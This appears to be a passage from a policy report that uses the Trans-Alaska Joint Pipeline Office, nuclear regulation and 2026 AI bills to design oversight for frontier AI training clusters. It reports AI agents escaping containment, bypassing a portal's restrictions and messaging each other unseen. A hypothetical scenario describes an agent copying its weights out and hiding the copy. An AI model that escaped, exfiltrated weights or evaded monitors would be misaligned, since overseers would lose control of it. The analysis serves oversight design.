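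Since 2018 the JPO has been a forum for sharing information. The agencies hold monthly meetings to coordinate inspections and discuss outside concerns. They also attend monthly "hot topics" meetings, which state officials said Alyeska leads, on subjects such as snow removal and ice along the pipeline. BLM's remaining employee in Valdez now works mainly on permits.

### GAO's review of 2025

GAO's auditors worked from February 2024 to June 2025. They interviewed officials from eight of the twelve agencies, four federal and four state, and read more than four years of meeting minutes. They also spoke to 13 stakeholders: five from industry, four from environmental, safety and technical groups, and four former JPO officials. They assessed the office against eight practices that GAO considers important when agencies work together.

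| Practice | Met? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring accountability | Yes | Officials from seven agencies said the JPO promotes it |
| Bridging organisational cultures | Yes | Officials from six agencies said the JPO does this well |
| Sustaining leadership | Yes | All eight agencies named the same two leaders |
| Including the relevant participants | Yes | Officials from six agencies agreed, and the minutes showed regular attendance |
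| Sharing resources and information | Yes | Officials from five agencies said the JPO does this well |
| Defining common outcomes | No | The office had dropped several of its 2008 goals |
| Clarifying roles | No | Officials from three agencies found the roles unclear |
| Updating written agreements | No | The 2008 agreement no longer described the office |

The JPO passed on five of the eight practices, but most of those passes depend on officials' opinions of their own work. The evidence for the failures is stronger, because anyone could compare the 2008 agreement with what the office now does. Officials from six agencies said that the JPO no longer sets priorities for oversight, and officials from five said that it no longer provides coordinated reviews. The eight practices also measure only how well agencies cooperate, so an office could pass on all of them and still miss a corroded pipe.

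GAO recommended that BLM work with the other agencies to redefine the JPO's goals, including what it tells the public, clarify each agency's role, and look for gaps in oversight. In its response, *GAO report looks at Joint Pipeline Office*, the council welcomed the recommendation but said it had hoped GAO would look for the gaps itself. The complaint is fair, because GAO left the search to the agencies whose oversight was in question. The council also doubted that the agencies had enough staff to carry out the recommendation after recent federal cuts.

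BLM accepted both recommendations, but both were still open in July 2026, according to GAO. BLM was reviewing the list of roles and developing a new public website for the JPO. A website would be welcome, but it would need to publish findings to replace the old monitoring reports.

### Was the decline a mistake?

Perhaps the office shrank because it had less to do, with fewer construction projects to review. After 1990, the federal pipeline safety agency, PHMSA, and its predecessor also gained much stronger rules on preventing damage, detecting leaks and qualifying workers. From 2000, the rules required operators to have programmes for managing the condition of pipelines that could affect populated or sensitive areas. Much of BLM's old engineering work would now duplicate PHMSA's.

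The accident record partly supports this view. Between 2015 and 2025, Alyeska had two accidents along the pipeline that affected people or the environment. Vapour ignited during an inspection in 2016, and oil spilled in 2022. Alyeska's accident rate was lower than that of half the operators with at least 300 miles of hazardous liquid pipeline. This is a decent but not outstanding result, and two accidents are too few to show a trend.

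The count also gives little information about the terminal, where most of the recent concerns arose. It does not include the vapour leaks of 2022, and the tank-cleaning fire followed in 2023. An inspector might reasonably conclude from the 800 miles of pipe alone that less joint work was needed, but probably not after looking at the terminal in Valdez.

BLM and its partners therefore had good reasons to do less joint engineering along the pipeline. Their reasons for no longer reporting to the public are less clear. A short joint report each year would have cost little, and writing it would have forced the agencies to notice that they disagreed about their roles.

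### Charging AI developers

New York has gone furthest towards cost recovery for AI. Its frontier developer law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must share the full cost of administering the law, including indirect costs (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A company that does not pay its share is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

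The new oversight office is part of the New York Department of Financial Services, which is already funded entirely by charges to the firms it regulates. Dividing the cost among several developers protects the office's budget if one of them leaves the market. In a hypothetical case where the office costs $6 million a year, four developers would each pay $1.5 million. If one left, the other three would each pay $2 million and the office would lose no funding. The JPO lacked this protection because it had only one operator to charge.

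New York's levy funds the duties in the law, which are mostly about documents and incident reports. It would not pay for inspecting a cluster unless the legislature added that duty.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fund the regulator much less generously. It would charge large developers enough to cover the cost of "administering this subsection", which covers only registration. The fees would therefore pay for a list of developers and their owners, but Congress would probably have to find money each year for reviewing incident reports, licensing auditors and preparing emergency orders. Replacing "subsection" with "Act" in that provision would solve much of the problem.

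Developers could easily afford to fund joint inspection. Congress gave the Commerce Department's CAISI at most $10 million for 2024, which is about 0.03 per cent of the estimated capital cost of the Abilene cluster.

### Paying the auditors

Illinois will require each large developer to hire its own auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also requires checks for conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has a similar audit rule, under which the developer would pay the auditor but could not make the payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

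An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. In 1993 BLM avoided this problem by choosing the auditor itself and having Alyeska pay. An AI agency could likewise choose the auditor and have the audited company pay.

Companies sometimes hire tough auditors. The pipeline's owners chose Arthur D. Little, which found more than 4,200 deficiencies, but they made that choice just after a congressional hearing, when a mild report would have convinced nobody. An AI developer would feel less pressure to choose a tough auditor in a year without such scrutiny.

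The FRONTIER Act adds some useful safeguards on the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that would check the largest developers. An IVO would have to send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time. It could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not warned about the weakness.

### Reports and whistleblowers

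New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both require a yearly government report from 2028, in which incidents are anonymised and combined. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might guess who was involved, but they would still not learn what the regulator thought of any company. The FRONTIER Act would also make developers publish their audits with sensitive parts removed, which is closer to what the JPO used to provide.

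Protection for employees who report problems varies widely:

- California lets covered employees sue a company that retaliates against them and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.
- Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. The employee gets monthly updates, and directors get a summary every quarter. Covered employees can also use a hotline run by the state attorney general.
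- New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

An anonymous channel offers limited protection when only five people worked on the system in question. The JPO's hotline also had the advantage of reaching an office whose members could inspect the equipment and order a repair. Illinois' internal channel goes to the company, and the state's attorney general presumably has few staff who can interpret a training log.

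ARI argues in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. But that channel would not cover a developer that ignores its own safety framework for months without an incident, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office does not mention protection against retaliation.

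Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help more. Employees could take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and those fired for doing so could be reinstated with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, describes the bill as also responding to allegations that AI companies use restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements, which discourage staff from speaking to the government. By June 2026, the bill had been in committee for more than a year.

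AI has no equivalent of the citizens' council. One reason is that people around Prince William Sound knew a spill would hit them, whereas the victims of a dangerous model could live anywhere. People who live near a data centre have more immediate concerns, such as noise and water. A council for AI would probably need members chosen for their expertise or to represent the wider public. It would probably also need a contract or statute that gives it access and steady funding.

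### Would growth prevent the same decline?

The JPO declined mainly because it ran short of projects as the pipeline aged. AI inspectors are unlikely to have that problem soon, given how fast companies are building clusters, but that growth could cause their office to decline for a different reason.

If an office has enough staff to inspect ten clusters a year, and the number of clusters starts at ten and doubles every year, after three years the office will be inspecting one in eight. Its staff would be as busy as ever, and the decline in coverage would not show in its budget or its number of inspections. Cost recovery could prevent this if the office were allowed to hire as its work grew, but not under a fixed ceiling like Alaska's.

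The office's coverage could also shrink while its budget grew, if more efficient training brought important models below a computing threshold that officials had no authority to lower.

BLM also stepped back because PHMSA had become more active, and something similar could happen in AI. If licensed auditors were examining every large developer, a state or CAISI might assume that the auditors were also covering computing records and network security. Fast growth would make that assumption more tempting, because every agency would be looking for work to drop.

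So growth probably wouldn't prevent a decline, but would change its cause. A law could reduce the risk by requiring a named public report every year and an outside review of the inspectorate every two or three years, instead of leaving both to the agencies. The FRONTIER Act already requires GAO to study the private verifiers every year, and Congress could extend that study to the officials who oversee them.

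## A joint office for one AI cluster, compared with other arrangements

Under existing law, a joint office could inspect an AI cluster's buildings and pollution and read what the developer must publish. It would need new statutes to examine or stop a training run. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal bill of 2026, would not create a joint federal-state inspection office, and the laws on AI developers in California, New York and Illinois do not create one either. The design here therefore applies the Alaska model to a hypothetical case.

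### The hypothetical campus

A cloud company owns a one-gigawatt campus on private land in Texas, including the chips. A developer in San Francisco rents the campus and splits a model's training run between it and a smaller site in New Mexico that the cloud company also owns.

If the Texas campus gets as much computing per watt as Abilene does, it has the computing power of about 850,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent use, it would do 3.4 × 10^20 operations a second and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 3.4 days. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is almost as long.

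The federal members of the office would be the Commerce Department's CAISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Energy Department and EPA. Texas and New Mexico would send their environmental regulators. California would send its Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and its attorney general.

| Function | Lead | Support | Law that exists | Law that is missing |
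|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site permits | Texas and New Mexico, each for its own site | EPA | Air, water and building law | None for the building |
| Security inspection | CISA | CAISI | CISA may test if the company asks | A right to enter and test without an invitation |
| Run reporting | CAISI | California; both site states | California's reports on new models | A duty to log computing by site and share the logs |
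| Model testing | CAISI | Energy Department laboratories | Voluntary agreements | A duty to submit models, including internal ones |
| Incident response | CISA | California; CAISI | California's incident reports | One notice that reaches every member |
| Stop orders | Secretary of Commerce | California's attorney general | Lawsuits under general law | A specific power to suspend a run |

Only the first row is complete. The federal government leads in most of the other rows because the run crosses a state border, and an order to one site would not stop the other site.

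The office should put most of its staff in San Francisco, near the developer's records and engineers, and one or two people at each site. The cloud company and the developer should have to name one agent to receive orders for both, as the pipeline's owners did.

Texas and New Mexico might not want to pay for this. In Alaska, one state office pays for other state agencies' representatives through separate agreements, according to a draft of the Joint Pipeline Office's *Memorandum of Agreement*. The Commerce Department could make similar agreements with the two states.

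### From first notice to stop order

An incident at OpenAI gives some realistic timings. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model used a gap in its network filter to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

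OpenAI had set itself a much shorter limit in August. It would halt a flagged process unless staff showed within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Suppose something worse happens at the Texas campus after Congress has enacted the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model and let state officials join federal inspections.

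1. **Monday, 2:00 a.m.** An agent gets out of its closed environment during training. The developer's monitor raises an alert at 2:15. The automatic stop fails, and an engineer halts that one job by hand at 4:45. The rest of the run continues in both states.
2. **6:00 a.m.** The developer sends one notice to the joint office, which passes it to every member. California's law alone would have allowed 15 days, because nobody's life is clearly in danger.
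3. **8:00 a.m.** The members set up a joint command. Inspectors in San Francisco start on the agent's messages, while CISA's specialists go through the cloud company's network records.
4. **Noon.** The network records show that 1.1 terabytes left the campus for an unknown server between 2:00 and 2:15. The model's weights take up two terabytes. The data was encrypted, so nobody can tell whether it was part of the weights.
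5. **3:00 p.m.** California wants the whole run suspended. The Commerce Department wants to cut the outside connections and let the run go on.
6. **6:00 p.m.** They have consulted and still disagree. California's attorney general asks a state judge for an injunction under general law. The run continues.
7. **Tuesday, 9:00 a.m.** An inspector finds a message in which the agent gave other agents the address of the copied weights. The Secretary of Commerce issues a provisional order to the developer.

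The joint command in step 3 comes from Alaska. The pipeline agencies' draft agreement commits them to the Incident Command System, a standard American method of running an emergency response. Under this system, when several agencies have jurisdiction, their representatives agree on one plan while each agency keeps its own authority.

The dispute in step 5 is over a legal threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also be present or impending before the Secretary can act. The Commerce Department's position is reasonable because an unidentified file may not meet that test. California's position is also reasonable because a copy of the weights would be almost impossible to get back.

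The Secretary's order should cover the run at both sites and the company's internal use of the model. The bill would require the order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the fault before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. Inspectors could confirm that the run had stopped by comparing the job records with the power readings at both sites.

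In the 31 hours between the escape and the order, the Texas campus could have done 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of a 10^26-operation run.

In Alaska, any agency with the power to stop the oil could have acted alone on Monday afternoon. Here only one official can stop the run, so California's caution has no effect unless a judge agrees with it. Congress could adopt the Alaskan arrangement by letting a state that hosts a site or the developer's headquarters suspend a run for 48 hours while the Secretary decides whether to extend the suspension.

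A false alarm that stopped the Texas campus for 48 hours would waste up to about $28 million, or less if the chips could do other work. This estimate assumes that the campus would cost about $26 billion, based on Abilene's prices, and that the equipment lasts five years, which comes to roughly $14 million a day. A state might also misuse stop orders to punish an unpopular company, so the law should allow only one per incident and permit a same-day appeal.

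The second step, in which the developer reports within hours, is probably the least realistic. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026 and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the message board its agents used before the attack on Hugging Face. A developer cannot report what it has not noticed, so the office would need to read samples of the agents' messages itself.

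### Stopping oil and stopping a model

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The system stops a job by refusing its requests to a model. Whenever a job needs output from the model, it sends a request, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still allowed to continue. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the job's next request fails. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that the 35 seconds come from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions that takes time to update. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request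 until Control Room is working again.

This last feature is a good one, and inspectors could test it by switching Control Room off during a drill. They could also time how long a halt takes. They should probably not have their own switch, because hackers would try to take control of it.

Oil is harder to stop because what is left in the pipe stays under pressure after the pumps shut down and the valves close. In October 2001 a man shot a hole in the Trans-Alaska Pipeline near Livengood. Alyeska stopped the flow, but crews needed about a day and a half to plug the hole, and more than 250,000 gallons escaped.

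A long pipeline shutdown can also be dangerous, because cold oil thickens and water in the pipe can freeze. When a leak at the first pump station stopped the pipeline in January 2011, regulators agreed to let Alyeska restart it temporarily before finishing the repair. An AI developer has less reason to hurry a restart, since it can resume a run from the last saved copy of the weights.

But the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. In September, more than two and a half hours passed between the escape and the manual stop, nearly 300 times as long. A faster switch would have helped only because the automatic stop had failed, and it would not have made the monitor detect the escape any sooner.

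Control Room is also limited to OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company's public services have separate shutdown procedures, 凤凰网 reported. An official who wanted to stop a model everywhere would have to name both in the order. Blocking output might not stop the first stage of training either, because the chips can adjust the weights then without any request for output. Stopping that stage would presumably require another switch.

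Blocking output also does not stop someone from copying the weights. A two-terabyte file takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and about 27 minutes at a tenth of that speed. At the faster speed, the transfer would finish long before a monitor that needed 15 minutes raised an alert.

Once a copy of the agent is outside the cluster, most of the work remains even after the original is halted. Officials would have to find the server running the copy, persuade or order its owner to shut it down, and check whether anyone had made further copies. They might need another country's help. The developer would have to cancel any passwords the agent had collected and warn the companies whose systems it could reach.

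A model's size can help investigators find where it is running. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a two-terabyte model takes at least 25 of them. Cloud companies could look for customers who had suddenly rented that many. But compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would reduce the number to seven, and many ordinary customers rent that many.

### One federal regulator with resident inspectors

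The federal government could instead give one agency all the powers over frontier AI, as Congress did for nuclear reactor safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor, inspects it and can order it to shut down. Since 1978 it has also had resident inspectors, who work at a plant every day.

Each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and there were about 150 in all in December 2022, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests of important equipment and check that the company has fixed earlier problems. Employees can come to them with safety concerns. When something goes wrong, they give the agency its first assessment.

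An inspector who spends years at one plant may come to identify with the people who run it. The NRC therefore moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years. It also discourages them from socializing with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors.

At the hypothetical campus, two resident inspectors could watch the developer's list of jobs, read its security alerts and sample the agents' messages. They would know what a normal day looked like, so they would probably notice that 1.1 terabytes was an unusual amount of data to leave at two in the morning, which a visiting inspector might miss. The residents should work mainly in the developer's operations room, because they couldn't tell what the chips in Texas were computing by looking at them.

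A single regulator could also act faster. In the hypothetical incident, the same agency would read the network records, find the message and issue the order without needing any state's agreement.

The weakness is that one decision can reduce inspection everywhere. In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that it expected to cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The agency says it also redesigned its security inspections to use about half the earlier resources. By 2028 operators will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test the guards at nuclear plants, and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

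The NRC has a reasonable case for some of this. It explains that some areas took a lot of inspectors' time and produced very few findings, and each operating plant will keep its two resident inspectors. But Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the House and Senate spending committees, questioned whether the agency had properly examined the combined effect on safety and independent oversight. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published their letter in September.

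It is too early to know whether the cuts have made any plant less safe. If they prove to be a mistake, no state has the authority to restore the inspections. Alaska had more protection against such cuts. When the federal Bureau of Land Management cut its engineering posts in 2018, the state's Department of Natural Resources still had its own lease and power to stop the oil.

### State programmes under federal agreement

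The NRC shares some of its other work with the states. Since 1959, federal law has let states take over the regulation of many radioactive materials by signing an agreement. About 40 states, known as Agreement States, have done so, including Texas, California and New Mexico. They oversee more than four-fifths of the country's licences for these materials, which have uses such as treating cancer and testing welds.

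The process has four main steps:

1. The governor certifies that the state has a suitable programme and wants to take over the work.
2. The NRC checks that the programme would protect the public adequately and is compatible with its own.
3. The two sign an agreement, and the NRC gives up its authority over the listed materials in that state. The state then issues the licences, inspects the users and enforces its own rules.
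4. The NRC reviews the programme every few years. It can take the work back if the state does it badly.

The third step is the main difference between this arrangement and both delegated air pollution programmes, where EPA can still enforce the rules, and the Joint Pipeline Office, whose member agencies kept all their authority.

The federal government keeps the most dangerous and most international work. It alone regulates the safety of nuclear reactors and uranium enrichment plants. It also controls imports and exports, disposal at sea, and amounts of uranium or plutonium large enough to sustain a chain reaction. States still have some influence over reactors. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court let California block new ones on economic grounds.

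An AI version could let Texas inspect the campus's chip inventory and network security under federal standards, while New Mexico did the same at its site. The federal government would remain responsible for model testing, reports on the whole run, and stop orders. If Texas did not want the work, a federal agency would do it.

This arrangement would suit routine checks at many sites. It would add less at the hypothetical campus, because a frontier training run has more in common with a reactor than with a hospital's radiation source. The federal government would probably keep the most important parts of oversight, and the states could do little if it neglected them.

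As a middle course, the same nuclear law lets the NRC arrange joint inspections with states while keeping all of its authority. Illinois has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants alongside the federal ones. This arrangement is close to a joint office, except that the NRC still makes the final decision on reactor safety.

### Private auditors under public licence

Government could also license private firms to carry out inspections, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers through its independent verification organisations (IVOs). Officials would still decide whether to act on the firms' findings.

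A private auditor would have some practical advantages at the hypothetical campus. It could follow the run across the state border without asking either state for permission, and it could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies. A federal agency might need months to hire a network security specialist whom a private firm could hire in a week.

The auditor could not stop the run. The IVO would have up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophe to the Secretary, long enough for the Texas campus to do 8.8 × 10^25 operations. The law should require an auditor who sees weights leaving the building to call immediately, though an auditor would presumably do so anyway.

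Licensed auditors could also work for a joint office instead of replacing one. If the office chose them and sent the bill to the developer, they would have less reason to be lenient.

### How the four compare

| | Joint office | One federal regulator | State programmes | Licensed auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow if members must agree; fast if one can act alone | Fastest, since one agency inspects and decides | Fast at one site; slower for a run in two states | Fast to inspect, but only government can order a stop |
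| Expertise | Federal testers work with people who know the site | Can train its own specialists and move them between sites | Each state needs its own | Easiest to hire |
| Secrecy | Most agencies and most disclosure laws | One set of rules; staff with clearances | State files for routine work; classified work stays federal | Few people see the records, but a firm may also work for rivals |
| Independence | A company would have to influence several agencies | Good, if residents rotate | Varies; a state may want the investment | Weakest when the developer chooses and pays |
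| Resistance to one government's neglect | Strongest, if the states have real powers | Weakest | Good against a lax state, poor against a lax federal agency | Depends on whether officials act on the reports |

A single federal regulator looks best for speed and secrecy. Both matter more for AI than they did for oil, because a pipeline regulator could often spend weeks on a corrosion problem and few people wanted to steal its files.

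The joint office has the advantage when one government loses interest, but only if the law lets the others act on their own. If Congress gave every power over training runs to the Secretary of Commerce, the office would have the disadvantages of many members without the main benefit, because the state members could complain about federal neglect but could not inspect or stop anything themselves.

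### Would agreement take too long?

The pipeline agencies have spent about three years on their latest agreement. In that time, the Texas campus could finish more than 300 runs of 10^26 operations each.

But that delay did not stop any inspections in Alaska. An AI office should agree on its yearly plan by consensus and leave emergencies to whoever has the power to act. Its agreement should also limit consultation in an emergency to, say, one hour. In the invented incident, that limit would have saved only two hours, because most of the delay came from missing evidence and from only one official having the power to order a stop.

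### Would secrets leak?

The company's secrets would include its training methods, its code and above all its weights. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret learned at work can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act, but that law does not cover state officials. Each state has its own rules on public records. In Texas, an agency that wants to withhold a document generally has to ask within ten business days for a ruling from the state attorney general. The company may argue for secrecy, but it might lose.

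A 2002 federal law offers a partial solution. If a company voluntarily gives CISA security information about critical infrastructure, the information stays exempt from state disclosure laws even after CISA shares it with a state. But officials cannot use that information directly in a civil case without the company's consent. Inspectors who wanted to impose a penalty would have to get their evidence another way, so Congress would need to write a stronger rule for compulsory inspections.

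The safest approach is to share fewer documents. Inspectors could read the records at the developer's offices and take away only cryptographic hashes of the files, and the joint office would not need a copy of the weights. The developer would keep its secrets, and the office could later use the hashes to prove whether a record was the same one its inspectors had read.

Classified tests are harder to share. State officials can get clearances, and a 2010 executive order set common rules for sharing classified information with them. But clearances often take months, so each state would need to get two or three people cleared before an incident. Nuclear weapons data also requires a separate form of access, which the Energy Department would probably give to very few state officials.

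State officials without security clearances could use a test result alone to check a repair, but not to judge whether the federal testers had been too lenient. A state official with a clearance could make that judgement, but might not be able to explain it to the governor's staff or in open court. A joint office would therefore give the states less independence on weapons risks than on computing records or network security.

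### Are there enough experts?

Suppose that Texas, New Mexico and California each hired two people to test networks, two to test models and two to read computing records. They would need 18 specialists. A shared team of eight might do the same work, because the two sites and the developer would rarely need everyone at once. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

Sharing reduces the number of experts the governments need, but it does not help them recruit any. Even the NRC, a well-established regulator, has trouble recruiting. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, an audit published in September 2026, reports a net loss of about 500 NRC staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. In 2024, Congress gave the agency new powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. Two years later it had used only the bonuses, paying a total of $335,000 to 18 people.

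An AI office would face stronger competition for staff. Borrowed laboratory scientists and private evaluators could help in the busiest periods. The office would also need permission to pay well above normal government salaries, and someone would have to make sure it used that permission.
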